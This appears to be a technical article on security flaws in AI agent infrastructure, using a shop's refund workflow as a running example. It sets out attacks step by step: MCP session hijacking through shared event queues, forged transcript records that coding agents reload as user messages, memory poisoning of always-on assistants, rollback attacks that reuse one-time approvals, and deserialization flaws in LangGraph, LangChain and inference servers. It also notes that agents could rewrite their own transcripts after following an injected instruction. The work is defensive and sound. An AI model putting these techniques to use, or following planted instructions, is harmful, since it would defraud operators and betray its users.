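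tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a blog post, considers keys based on a step's position in the agent's plan. These catch a retry of the same step, but not an agent that decides at two different points to send the same email. For such cases the post describes comparing the meaning of each proposed call with recent ones and asking for confirmation if they are very similar, at a score of roughly 0.85 to 0.9. For refunds this would be a poor substitute for a number. Two customers with cracked kettles might file nearly identical requests, and both could be owed money.

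A tool's label can also be wrong about whether the tool is safe to call again. MCP lets developers label a tool as idempotent, but the protocol doesn't check the label against what the tool does. Munjal's slides for an MCP developer conference show a refund tool with this label set to true, marked "the lie". A model that relies on a false label may retry a payment that has already gone through.

### Who is responsible for idempotency in MCP

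In its section on tokens and sessions, the NSA gives idempotency as an example of a detail that MCP leaves to the underlying specifications: JSON-RPC, the message format MCP uses, and whatever message queue the operator has chosen. Because MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the responsibility falls to the client side, and the NSA warns that developers may implement it badly or overlook it entirely.

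Neither of those layers solves the problem. JSON-RPC gives each request an ID, but Alexander (2026) points out in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that it doesn't require IDs to be unique. It only requires the receiver to repeat the ID in its answer. AWS, as the queue operator, asks the application to handle duplicates. If the developer assumes that another layer will handle them, the application may issue a refund twice.

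The NSA recommends adding expiry times and replay protection to MCP messages and tying each request cryptographically to its time and context. This would catch an old refund message that someone resends. The payout worker would still need its table, because a legitimate redelivery 30 seconds later is well within any reasonable expiry time.

### An event delivered by another server

MCP's own security guidance describes an attack in which a shared queue carries a message to the wrong person. In protocol versions up to November 2025, a server could give each client a *session ID*, which the client sent with every later request. Operators often run several copies of a server to handle more traffic, and those copies may use a shared queue to pass events to clients. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) sets out the attack in six steps:

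1. A client connects to server A and receives a session ID.
2. An attacker obtains or guesses that ID and sends a malicious event to server B under it.
3. Server B puts the event in the shared queue, filed under the session ID.
4. Server A checks the queue for events in its client's session and finds the attacker's.
5. Server A sends it to the client as a delayed or resumed response.
6. The client acts on it.

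If the client were the assistant that staff use to review refunds, the event could contain a false statement that a manager had already cleared a $500 claim. The assistant would receive the event over an encrypted connection from the server it had logged in to. The attacker doesn't need access to server A or the queue, because server B publishes the event for them. Server B treats the session ID, which is only an address, as proof that the sender belongs to the session.

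The guidance also describes two variations. In one, the attacker starts a request and breaks it off before the response arrives. Some servers let clients resume an interrupted stream, so the victim's client may receive the response instead. In the other, the attacker triggers a notice that the server's list of tools has changed, which leaves the victim's client with unexpected tools enabled. An attacker can also skip the queue and call the server directly with the stolen ID, if the server requires no other proof.

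The guidance forbids servers from using sessions for authentication and requires servers that implement authorization to verify every incoming request. It also recommends using random session IDs and storing queued events under the key `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from the caller's verified token. An attacker's event is then stored under the attacker's own user ID, so server A never retrieves it with the victim's events.

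Developers have made this mistake in published software. Alexander reports that the session manager in MCP's Python toolkit routed requests by session ID alone, without checking that the caller had opened the session. The security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6515, a flaw that could let attackers hijack session IDs in oatpp-mcp, an MCP implementation for the Oat++ framework. Vulners' *Session Hijacking* describes a flaw in MCP's Ruby toolkit that let anyone with a valid session ID take over the victim's event stream and read its data. All three are disclosed flaws, not reported attacks on live agent systems.

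### MCP without sessions

The version of MCP published on July 28, 2026 removed sessions, along with the session header and the opening handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries what a server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that supports only the new version should ignore a session ID from an older client. The attacker in the six steps above no longer has a session ID to queue an event under. The new version also ended resumable streams, which prevents the variation of the attack that uses an interrupted request.

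Sessions were removed mainly for reasons other than security. Alexander, who proposed removing them, argues that they never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one for as long as they were running. Sessions also made it harder to cache lists of tools. An automated survey used a language model to classify the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. It found that 90% did not use the session ID in their own logic, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied authentication data to it. Most servers therefore had little to rewrite, but the 0.5% that tied authentication data to the session ID need a careful review.

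Without a session, a server can't rely on a check it made when the client first connected. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the companion proposal that removed the handshake, notes that the server must authenticate and authorize each request separately.

The change doesn't prevent double refunds. If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new request ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but by then it may already have sent the payment. If it has, the second request still looks new, and the customer receives another $42. A refund tool should therefore take the refund number as an argument and check it against the shop's table. For work that must survive a lost connection, Hefner and Roth direct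 developers to MCP's Tasks feature, which lets a client fetch the result later.

Applications can still keep their own state. Instead of using a hidden session, a server returns a *handle*, such as `basket_id`, which the model includes in later calls. A server may also send the state itself to the client to store, which carries other risks. The current Model Context Protocol guidance replaces its section on session hijacking with one on handles, because an attacker who learns or guesses a handle can change another user's data if the server doesn't check who owns the handle. The remedy is nearly the same as before. The server stores the data under `<user_id>:<handle>` and rejects the handle from anyone else. If servers still share an event queue, the operator needs to apply the same rule there, or the old attack will work with a handle in place of the session ID.

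Handles are easier to leak than session IDs were. Alexander expects them to appear in chat logs, copied text and the prompts that one agent gives another. He compares them to the ID in a Google Docs address, which identifies a document but doesn't grant access to it. A server without user accounts has nothing else to check, so its handles work like bearer credentials. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime.

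Older deployments will keep their sessions for some time, because no version of the protocol supported both designs. A server that depends on sessions stays on an earlier version until its developers rewrite it, and newer clients can still use that version to communicate with it. Until the rewrite, the server's operator needs to tie each session ID to a user, in the queue as well as in the server.

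## Saved state and resumed runs

While the kettle refund waits for a staff member's approval, it exists only as a checkpoint in a database. SQS keeps an uncollected message for at most 14 days, but a checkpoint can remain usable for months, and a run can resume from it several times.

### How LangGraph saves and resumes a run

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a model call or a payment. A *superstep* is one round in which all the scheduled nodes run, possibly in parallel. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that LangGraph saves a snapshot after every superstep and stores it under a *thread ID* that the application chooses.

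Suppose the refund workflow has one node each for proposing, approving, paying and recording the refund. The snapshot after the approval would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "values": {"approved": true, "limit": 50, "amount": 42, "payee": "card_7730"},
  "next": ["pay"],
  "config": {"thread_id": "rf_3391"},
  "metadata": {"source": "loop", "step": 2}
}
```

In a LangGraph snapshot, `values` holds the payload, and `next` names the node that runs when a worker picks up the task. An application can edit a saved run with `update_state`, which adds a new snapshot and keeps the old one. The caller can also choose which node the edit appears to come from, which affects what runs next. Someone with access to this function could set `approved` to true or make the edit appear to come from the approval node. LangGraph labels the new snapshot's source as `update`, so a worker could be programmed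 to reject it for payments. This check wouldn't stop an attacker who can write directly to the database, because they could enter any label.

A node pauses for a person's answer by calling the `interrupt` function. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely. The application continues the run by sending an answer under the same thread ID. In one of LangChain's examples, a request to transfer $500 goes ahead when the application sends the value `True`. Developers can have LangGraph check the form of an answer, but a `True` from an attacker would pass that check. The thread ID only identifies the saved run, so the application has to establish who is answering and whether they may approve the request.

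When the run resumes, the paused node starts again from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs a second time. If the shop's approval node also opened a ticket for the reviewer before pausing, every refund would produce two tickets. In a forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer asks how to make such code run only once. The workaround under discussion is to split the node in two.

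Resuming a finished run from its latest snapshot is harmless, because LangChain returns the saved result without running any nodes. The risk arises when an operator resumes from an earlier snapshot, because LangGraph keeps the results from before that point and repeats everything after it, including model calls and requests to outside services. LangGraph sets no default limit on how long it keeps snapshots, so the one in which the refund is approved but not yet paid stays available.

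A resumed run can go wrong if someone has altered the saved state, which a signature can expose, or if the state is genuine but no longer valid.

### Forged transcripts in coding agents

Coding agents save their sessions as transcripts on the developer's machine. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI check when they reload a transcript. Each run took place in a fresh container with no internet access. The researchers added a record to the saved transcript and resumed the session.

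When the forged record matched the transcript's format, the program loaded it into the model's input as a message from the user. This happened in all 24 runs, eight for each of the three programs. The programs ignored records in the wrong format in all 18 control runs, so they were checking a record's format but not its origin. The researchers' first attempt had used the wrong format, which made all three programs look protected.

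A forged record gives an attacker more than ordinary prompt injection does, because it appears to be the user's own request. Text planted on a web page reaches the model as outside content, which a model may have learned to distrust. The experiment shows only that the programs load forged records. Li and colleagues used harmless text and did not measure how often a model would follow a harmful instruction.

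The attack requires write access to the user's files, so the researchers don't consider it an exploit, though they notified the vendors. On a laptop, an attacker with that access can often do worse things directly. That reasoning is weaker for an agent split across services. A reporting tool might be able to write to the shop's checkpoint store without access to the payment key, and a forged record would then let it influence payments, which it otherwise couldn't do.

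The agent itself may have the access needed to alter its saved state. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts. If the model followed an injected instruction once, it could therefore leave a false user message for later sessions. Gemini CLI refused the edit because it filters a certain kind of shell command, not because it protects the transcript.

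The three programs handled permissions more safely, since none of them carried over the earlier session's permission mode. Claude Code did keep a scheduled task, but the task did not run during the test. Li and colleagues recommend that an agent verify what it loads and ask the user again about any schedule it restores.

### Memory that the agent writes itself

An attacker with no access to the store can try to get the agent to write the false state. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested this on always-on assistants such as OpenClaw, which have lasting access to a user's files and credentials. Their benchmark contains 406 attack tasks, 60 of which concern persistent state. These fall into four categories:

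- The user asks the agent to process an email or document, and the agent stores a planted instruction from it in memory.
- A malicious Skill, an add-on package for the agent, writes to memory directly.
- An ordinary piece of work leaves harmful or sensitive content in memory as a side effect.
- The attack changes the settings of the gateway, the program that runs the agent.

Each task ran on the real platform software in a fresh container. The evaluator then restarted the gateway and held a new, innocent conversation to see whether the planted content still affected the agent. Each task started with a score of 1 and lost 0.4 if the content survived the restart and 0.6 if it changed the agent's behavior. The deduction for changed behavior was larger because content that survives but never influences anything does less harm.

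The table gives the share of the 60 attacks that succeeded. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts. SeClaw is a variant of OpenClaw with many added defenses, including memory audits and snapshots for rollback.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 57% | 62% |
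| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 40% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 18% | 32% |

SeClaw roughly halved the rate for the two GPT models, but Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on it than on plain OpenClaw. One task accounts for almost two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. Newer models may also score differently.

The most relevant result for saved state is Niu and colleagues' estimate that SeClaw's memory audit and rollback lowered the attack rate by about one percentage point on the three categories that involve memory. SeClaw had more success by shortening the list of settings, which made six of the ten attacks on the gateway's configuration impossible.

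### When a genuine checkpoint is no longer valid

Wu and colleagues studied attacks in which nobody alters the checkpoint. Their attacker knows the workflow, can influence some of the agent's inputs or a service's replies, and can provoke an error that leads to a rollback. The attacker can't edit saved state or forge an approval.

*Execution continuity* requires every security-relevant state, decision, assumption and effect that a run carries across a recovery to fit a single valid, uninterrupted history. A run can violate this by resuming from a combination of facts that were never all true at the same time, or by taking a step that an uninterrupted run could not take, such as reusing a one-time approval.

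Violations arise because a checkpoint covers only part of what a run depends on. The frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records, such as messages and progress. The agents Hermes and Cline save the project files they work on. E2B, a hosting service for agents, saves an entire sandbox, including its files and the memory of its running programs. None of them can reverse changes to the outside world, such as a payment that has already been sent.

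Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- *Incomplete internal state coverage.* The checkpoint leaves out something that the run needs. After a crash, an agent still has its note that a deployment file passed validation, but the file itself has reverted to a version that nobody validated.
- *Inconsistent checkpoint state.* The checkpoint combines parts from different moments. An agent recovers its conversation from after a successful test, together with the code from before the fix.
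- *External state mismatch.* The world has changed since the save. A restored list of recipients still includes an employee who has left, and the agent sends that person confidential documents.
- *Unbound nondeterministic replay.* A repeated step turns out differently, but an earlier approval or check remains in force. This also allows repeated attempts: if a release depends on a random sample of tests, an attacker can keep causing rollbacks until the sample misses the defect.
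- *Unrecorded external effects.* An action succeeded, but the rollback erased the agent's record of it. An agent creates a cloud credential, crashes and creates another, leaving the original active with nobody keeping track of it.

### Three attacks that leave the checkpoint intact

The researchers turned three of these failures into working attacks. In the Hermes attack, the attacker supplies a malicious skill, and the user asks the agent to remove malware from a project and prepare a release. Hermes saves the project files just before the agent edits them. The agent removes the malware, and the cleaned project passes a security check. The skill then causes an error by sending the agent to look for a release file in the wrong place, and recommends a rollback. When the user rolls back, the infected files return but the passed check stays in the agent's state, so the agent releases the malware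 as verified. A recent tool for detecting malicious skills did not flag this one.

The attack on Cline takes place during a mailbox migration. The agent tests a forwarding rule on a disposable mailbox, then selects the user's real mailbox for a read-only check by a service that the attacker controls. That service returns an error, and the user restores Cline's task history to the moment before the test. The restore doesn't affect the mail system, which still has the real mailbox selected. When the agent repeats the test, it installs the rule on the real mailbox, and the user's email starts being forwarded.

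The LangGraph attack could work almost unchanged on the kettle refund. In that attack, one node both pays an invoice and fetches the receipt, and LangGraph saves a snapshot only after the node has finished. After the user approves the invoice and the payment goes through, the attacker, who runs the receipt service, returns an error. The latest snapshot contains the approval but no payment, so the resumed run pays again. The attack works only if the payment request has no idempotency key.

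Recovery can go wrong whether a workflow saves its state before or after it acts. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. When the workflow acted before saving, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it saved before acting, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. For the 30 payment workflows, the figures were 28 and 29.

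### How often the failures occur

To measure how common these failures are, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks on each of the five systems, or 1,735 executions in total. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution and checked for each failure. The table shows how many of the 347 executions on each system had each failure.

| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
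|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All executions | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B avoids the two internal failures because it captures a sandbox's files and memory at the same moment. Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation to different points, which explains their many inconsistent checkpoints. The systems also save at different times, so Wu and colleagues caution against reading the table as a security ranking.

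The study counted a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That includes many ordinary errors, so the high percentages do not mean that an attacker could exploit two thirds of all runs. However, the researchers used malicious skills to build attacks for a sample of 30 confirmed failures, and all 30 worked. Unrecorded effects are rare in the table mainly because few benchmark tasks do anything lasting outside the test system, whereas a refund workflow does so every time it succeeds.

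### Spending one approval twice

Suppose the shop's review page now signs an approval for a single payment of $42 to `card_7730`, and the checkpoint store attaches a MAC to every snapshot. After paying, the workflow sets the `approval_used` field to true.

1. A staff member approves the refund, and the workflow saves snapshot A. In it, `approval_used` is false and the next step is the payment.
2. The payout worker verifies the signature and sends $42.
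3. The workflow saves snapshot B, in which `approval_used` is true.
4. An engineer who is investigating a problem with receipts restores snapshot A and resumes the run.
5. The payout worker verifies the MAC on the snapshot and the signature on the approval. Both are valid and `approval_used` is false, so it sends another $42.

The customer now has $84, although every proof is genuine. The approval allowed a single use, but the only record of that use was in the state the engineer replaced. The payout worker's own table of paid refunds would have stopped the repeat payment, unless someone had also restored that table to the same earlier moment.

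*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same weakness with an agent that deletes customer data. A dishonest employee obtains a manager's one-time approval token to delete one customer's records. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's records. An approval service that checked only the signature accepted the used token in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows directly from what each service checks. If the shop's approvals did not name an order, the same trick could send the second $42 to another customer.

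The researchers also tested payments through a simulated bank that recognized duplicates by their request ID. The agent made a duplicate payment after each of the 10 restores because the model generated a new ID each time. It made none in the 10 runs without a restore. The problem also occurs in software other than agents. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

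### ElephantAgent: a record that the host can't roll back

A list of used approvals protects one fact. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, aim to detect any rollback of the context that guides an agent's decisions. That context includes the descriptions of its tools, its standing instructions, its transcript and selected notes. ElephantAgent computes a *digest* of this state, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the state changes, and keeps the latest approved digest in a ledger away from the machine that stores the agent's files. Each query then follows these steps:

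1. A component called the Context Guard computes the digest of the local state.
2. It asks the ledger for the latest approved digest and includes a fresh random number. The ledger has to sign its answer together with that number, so an attacker can't substitute an old answer.
3. If the two digests differ, the guard stops the query before the agent acts on the state.
4. If they match, the agent carries out the query.
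5. The guard computes the digest of the new state, adds it to the ledger and, once it has a signed receipt, saves the new state locally.

The ledger's location is essential because restoring an older state also restores any signature or list of approved tool descriptions saved with it. Jin and colleagues tested this with an agent whose instructions named an outside vendor as the approved code reviewer. A later version withdrew that approval and required an internal reviewer for confidential code. The attacker restored the older version, and the user asked the agent to submit a confidential patch to the approved reviewer.

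The unprotected agent sent the patch to the outside vendor in all 10 trials. Four of five existing defenses also failed in all 10, including one that signs every memory entry and one that pins tool descriptions. The fifth, which uses a model to judge whether memories are consistent, failed in 7. The agent with ElephantAgent refused to send the patch in all 10. ElephantAgent also withstood 140 attacks on the mechanism itself, such as impersonating the ledger or crashing the guard during an update.

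Jin and colleagues prove that an agent protected in this way acts only on the latest properly produced state, under several assumptions:

- The guard and the ledger run in *trusted execution environments*, areas of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, and this isolation holds.
- Nothing reaches the agent without passing through the guard.
- The ledger works correctly, and the guard can verify that it is talking to the real one.
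- Nobody can forge a signature or find two states with the same digest.
- The user who approves the initial state and any later manual edits is honest, and the attacker controls neither the model nor the connection to it.

On five coding tasks, ElephantAgent took only 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as the unprotected agent, once the researchers had removed variation in the model's response time. This added 0.6 to 1 second per trial to tasks that took about 9 to 54 seconds. Verifying the ledger took another 1.6 seconds, but only at the first start and after a recovery. The prototype needed processors with the right security features and ran five copies of the ledger on two machines, so an operator also has more infrastructure to maintain. The work per query grows with the size of the saved state, although the researchers attribute this to their implementation and say a better one could avoid it.

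ElephantAgent stops when anything fails to match. An attacker who can block access to the ledger or delete the saved files can therefore halt the agent, but can't mislead it. Files in the agent's workspace are outside the digest, because other programs change them all the time. When the researchers planted an instruction in such a file, every check passed and the text entered the transcript as an ordinary tool result. The ledger also accepts a prompt injection that arrives through a normal query. An auditor can later use the ledger to find the step where the injected text came in and restore an earlier state, but this also discards legitimate changes made since then.

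In the refund example, ElephantAgent would detect the engineer's return to snapshot A if the protected state included the checkpoint. It would not detect the LangGraph attack, because the failure came before the workflow could save anything about the payment, so the snapshot from before the payment was still the latest one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a crash between an outside action and the ledger entry can lead the agent to repeat the action.

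### What to check again on resume

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) requires fresh authorization for any agent version restored by rollback. The restored version does not regain its old authority or any budget it had already spent. This is not yet common practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent state and found only 27 that offer any way to roll back. It criticizes the field for treating rollback as a feature to add, rather than as a step that must itself respect limits on authority.

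In the shop, the payout worker can use the checkpoint to find its place in the workflow and use current records to decide whether it may pay.

The worker checks with the review service that the approval exists, that nobody has withdrawn it and that the shop has not already used it. It also compares the order, amount and payee with those the reviewer saw. If the model proposes a different amount after a rollback, the reviewer has to decide again. Approvals should contain exact values, because an approval for "the current refund" could apply to a different refund after a restore. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions that depend on context in the saved state of their test runs, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state".

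LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer, so weeks may pass between the request and the payment. By then the customer may have lost access to the account, the reviewer may have left the company, or the shop may have lowered its limit to $30. The worker should look these facts up in the account system and the shop's settings, and request a new token to replace the one in the checkpoint. If the shop wants to honor the old limit for requests made before the change, it should put that rule in its code, so that the result doesn't depend on which snapshot a worker loads. Each request should also name its target in full. The attack on Cline worked because the agent relied on whichever mailbox the mail system had selected.

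**Actions already taken.** Before paying, the worker checks the status of refund `rf_3391` with the payment provider. If the money has gone out, the worker records the receipt and moves on to the next step. If the provider can't confirm whether it has paid, the worker should leave the refund on hold for a person to resolve, since a late refund is easier to correct than a second payment. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general check, in which a proxy logs every irreversible action and, after a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. The proxy would return the earlier result for a repeated request. It would block a request that differs in substance, such as a payment to someone else, until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. They have not built it, and they note that the model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it.

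## Payloads that run code when loaded

Before a worker can check whether a saved approval is still valid, it has to convert the stored bytes into data its program can use. With some formats, this conversion alone can run an attacker's code.

*Serialization* converts a program's data into bytes for storage or sending, and *deserialization* reverses it. The refund payload is in JSON, which can hold only text, numbers, true/false values, empty values, lists and named fields. Programs also work with richer objects, such as a date or a chat message with its own functions, and JSON has no built-in way to record what kind of object a value was. Python's built-in format, *pickle*, can store almost any object because it records instructions for rebuilding it, including which functions to call and with what arguments. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, says Python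 runs these instructions as it reads the data. Pickle doesn't restrict them to harmless functions, so whoever wrote the bytes decides what code the receiving machine runs.

Checking the contents after loading is therefore too late. Orca Security describes a server that passed bytes from the network straight to pickle and wrapped the call in an error handler. The handler could catch only errors that came after the attacker's code had run. If the payout worker unpickled a message and then compared `amount` with `limit`, the attacker would already have control before the comparison.

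MessagePack, or msgpack, is a compact binary format similar to JSON that lets developers add their own data types and supply the code that rebuilds them. If that code calls whatever function is named in the payload, msgpack is no safer than pickle.

### Four flaws in LangGraph

LangGraph, the framework behind the checkpoints described earlier, serializes them with a component called `JsonPlusSerializer`. It normally uses msgpack but still supports other formats for older checkpoints and for data that msgpack can't handle. LangGraph's maintainers published four advisories about it between November 2025 and May 2026. The scores below are on the industry's ten-point severity scale (CVSS), but the first uses a newer version than the others.

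| Flaw | Default setting | What the attacker must control | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Vulnerable | Data that the application saves in a checkpoint | 7.4 | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-27794 | Caching off, but vulnerable once a developer enables it | Contents of the cache | 6.6 | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Vulnerable | Saved checkpoints | 6.8 | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode switched on |
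| CVE-2026-48775 | Vulnerable | Saved checkpoints | 6.8 | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

The first flaw required the least access, since an attacker only had to get the application to save their data in the serializer's JSON mode. According to OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025), the serializer switched to this mode when certain invalid characters made msgpack fail, and the loader could then call a function named in the data. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution.) If the shop stored `notes` strictly as text, a customer couldn't submit such a structure there, but a shop that saved the whole request as it arrived might be exposed. The fix limits the loader to a list of approved classes and stops saving new checkpoints in JSON mode.

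The second flaw is in the cache, which saves the results of steps so that LangGraph doesn't have to repeat them. OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) explains that once a developer turned caching on, the serializer could fall back to pickle. The attacker needed write access to the cache, for example through a Redis server with a weak password or none. Version 4.0.0 turns the pickle fallback off by default.

The third flaw affects ordinary msgpack checkpoints. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) lists version 1.0.10 as the fix, but according to GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), that version still rebuilds unapproved types by default and only logs a warning. To block them, operators have to switch on a strict mode, which permits only a small built-in set, such as dates and decimal numbers, plus the types the workflow declares. Even then, LangGraph may skip the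 check if the checkpointer doesn't support a list of permitted types, and a developer's own loading code can bypass it.

The fourth flaw is again in the JSON path. OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) reports that every checkpointer shipped with LangGraph used the affected serializer by default, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-48775* adds that versions of the main langgraph package before 1.2.2 are also vulnerable. The fix restricts what the loader can rebuild. Since moving to msgpack, LangGraph had kept the removed behavior only to load older checkpoints. Some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries instead of the original objects.

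Three of the four flaws are in a fallback or a leftover format. LangGraph stores each checkpoint with a label that determines which format the loader uses, so anyone who can write the record can also choose the weakest decoder still available. Orca Security found a similar problem in a proposed patch for another program. The patch tried msgpack first and used pickle if that failed, so an attacker's pickle would fail as msgpack and reach the old decoder anyway.

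### How much damage write access allows

LangGraph's maintainers describe the third and fourth flaws as "defense-in-depth" issues because an attacker must first be able to change saved checkpoints, which in most deployments "already implies a serious incident". They knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out in existing deployments.

This argument has some force, because in the unprotected refund workflow, someone who can edit a checkpoint can already take $5,000 without running any code. But if the payout worker confirms each approval with the review service and keeps its own table of paid refunds, a forged checkpoint gains the attacker little. Code running inside the worker can still skip both checks, read the payment key and use it directly. The advisories acknowledge this step from write access to code execution and warn that it may expose secrets and other systems.

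An attacker who runs code on the agent worker would gain model API keys, the full conversation history, customer data and a foothold in the internal network, according to the security company Check Point. A reporting tool that needs to write one field to a shared database should not be able to obtain any of these.

The risk from write access also depends on how hard that access is to get. The Zero Day Initiative team that found the cache flaw scores it 8.1 in *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), while the maintainers score it 6.6. The two assessments differ only on the privileges an attacker needs, which the team rates as none and the maintainers rate as high. The higher score fits a Redis server without a password, an example given in the maintainers' own advisory, while the lower one fits a cache that only a few administrators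 can change.

In some deployments, an attacker didn't need write access at all. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, combined the msgpack flaw with a weakness in how LangGraph searched its checkpoint history:

1. The application let users filter the history and passed their filter to LangGraph.
2. LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer copied field names from the filter directly into its database query.
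3. An attacker could use a field name to change the query, so that the results included a checkpoint that had never been in the database.
4. LangGraph loaded the false checkpoint, and the msgpack flaw ran the attacker's code.

The attacker had only made a read request. The attack required a self-hosted application that exposed the history function and let users control its filter. The Redis checkpointer had the same kind of query flaw. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable to this attack.

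Porat's team reported the flaws on November 19, 2025, and LangChain fixed the SQLite query on December 10. In March 2026, the maintainers said they knew of no practical route. By then that could have been true of updated SQLite deployments, but it was not true of applications that met Porat's conditions and still ran the old package. The maintainers' argument is therefore reasonable for a store that only one service can write to and whose queries users can't influence. It is weak for a shared store, and it doesn't cover the first flaw, where the application itself saved the attacker's data.

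Porat also reports that the JSON loader in the code the team examined did not lead to code execution, so the fourth flaw may be harder to exploit than its score suggests.

### Model output that LangChain mistook for objects

LangChain's core library had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664, which an attacker could reach through a language model's output. The library marks its own serialized objects with a field named `lc`. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* explains that the functions for saving data did not distinguish this marker from a field of the same name in user data. When loading that data, LangChain treated it as one of its own objects.

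The most common route was prompt injection, which could let an attacker influence the extra fields that accompany a model's answer. Some of LangChain's streaming functions then saved and reloaded those fields automatically. In the refund workflow, a customer might do this through `notes`, without access to any queue or database. Under the old defaults, the attacker could make LangChain load secrets from the server's environment variables into the data, and could also create objects from LangChain's own packages. Some of these objects contact the network or open files as soon as they are created.

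Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that the flaw allows arbitrary code execution. LangChain's advisory doesn't claim this, and notes that the loader already blocked classes from outside its trusted packages. But it warns that Jinja2 text templates can run Python code, which may explain Red Hat's assessment.

OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) scores the flaw at 9.3 and lists fixes in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The JavaScript library had a matching flaw, which GitLab scores at 8.6 and which was fixed in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8. Besides correcting the marker, the Python update limits which classes the loader can create, stops it from reading secrets by default and blocks Jinja2 templates.

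### Queue code copied between inference servers

An *inference server* runs a language model and answers requests from programs such as the agent worker. It often consists of several processes, which may exchange work through the messaging library ZeroMQ. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled whatever arrived on a ZeroMQ connection that required no login, so one message could run code on the server.

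Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in other companies' products. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used inference server, begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo calls the pattern ShadowMQ (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Researchers have since found more cases. CERT/CC's advisory from March 2026 covers two SGLang flaws that Orca Security scores at 9.8, both in optional features that a standard text-only server doesn't use. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes another SGLang flaw, which had no patch on July 16. SGLang's maintainers had begun moving to msgpack by then, but messages between its processes still used pickle by default. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports a flaw, also scored at 9.8, in a program that shares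 cached data between model workers. The program sent its messages in msgpack, but one extension type passed its contents to pickle.

| Product | Flaw | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Addressed in May 2025 by making a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Addressed in May 2025 by adding a MAC to messages |
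| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed in June 2025 by replacing pickle with msgpack |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None assigned | Unpatched when Oligo published its report |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Fixed in version 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | No patch as of July 16, 2026 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Fixed in version 0.5.6 |

NVIDIA's MAC restricts who can send a pickle that the server will load, but an attacker who takes over a process with the key can still run code on the other processes. Meta's change to JSON is a stronger fix because it prevents any sender from running code this way.

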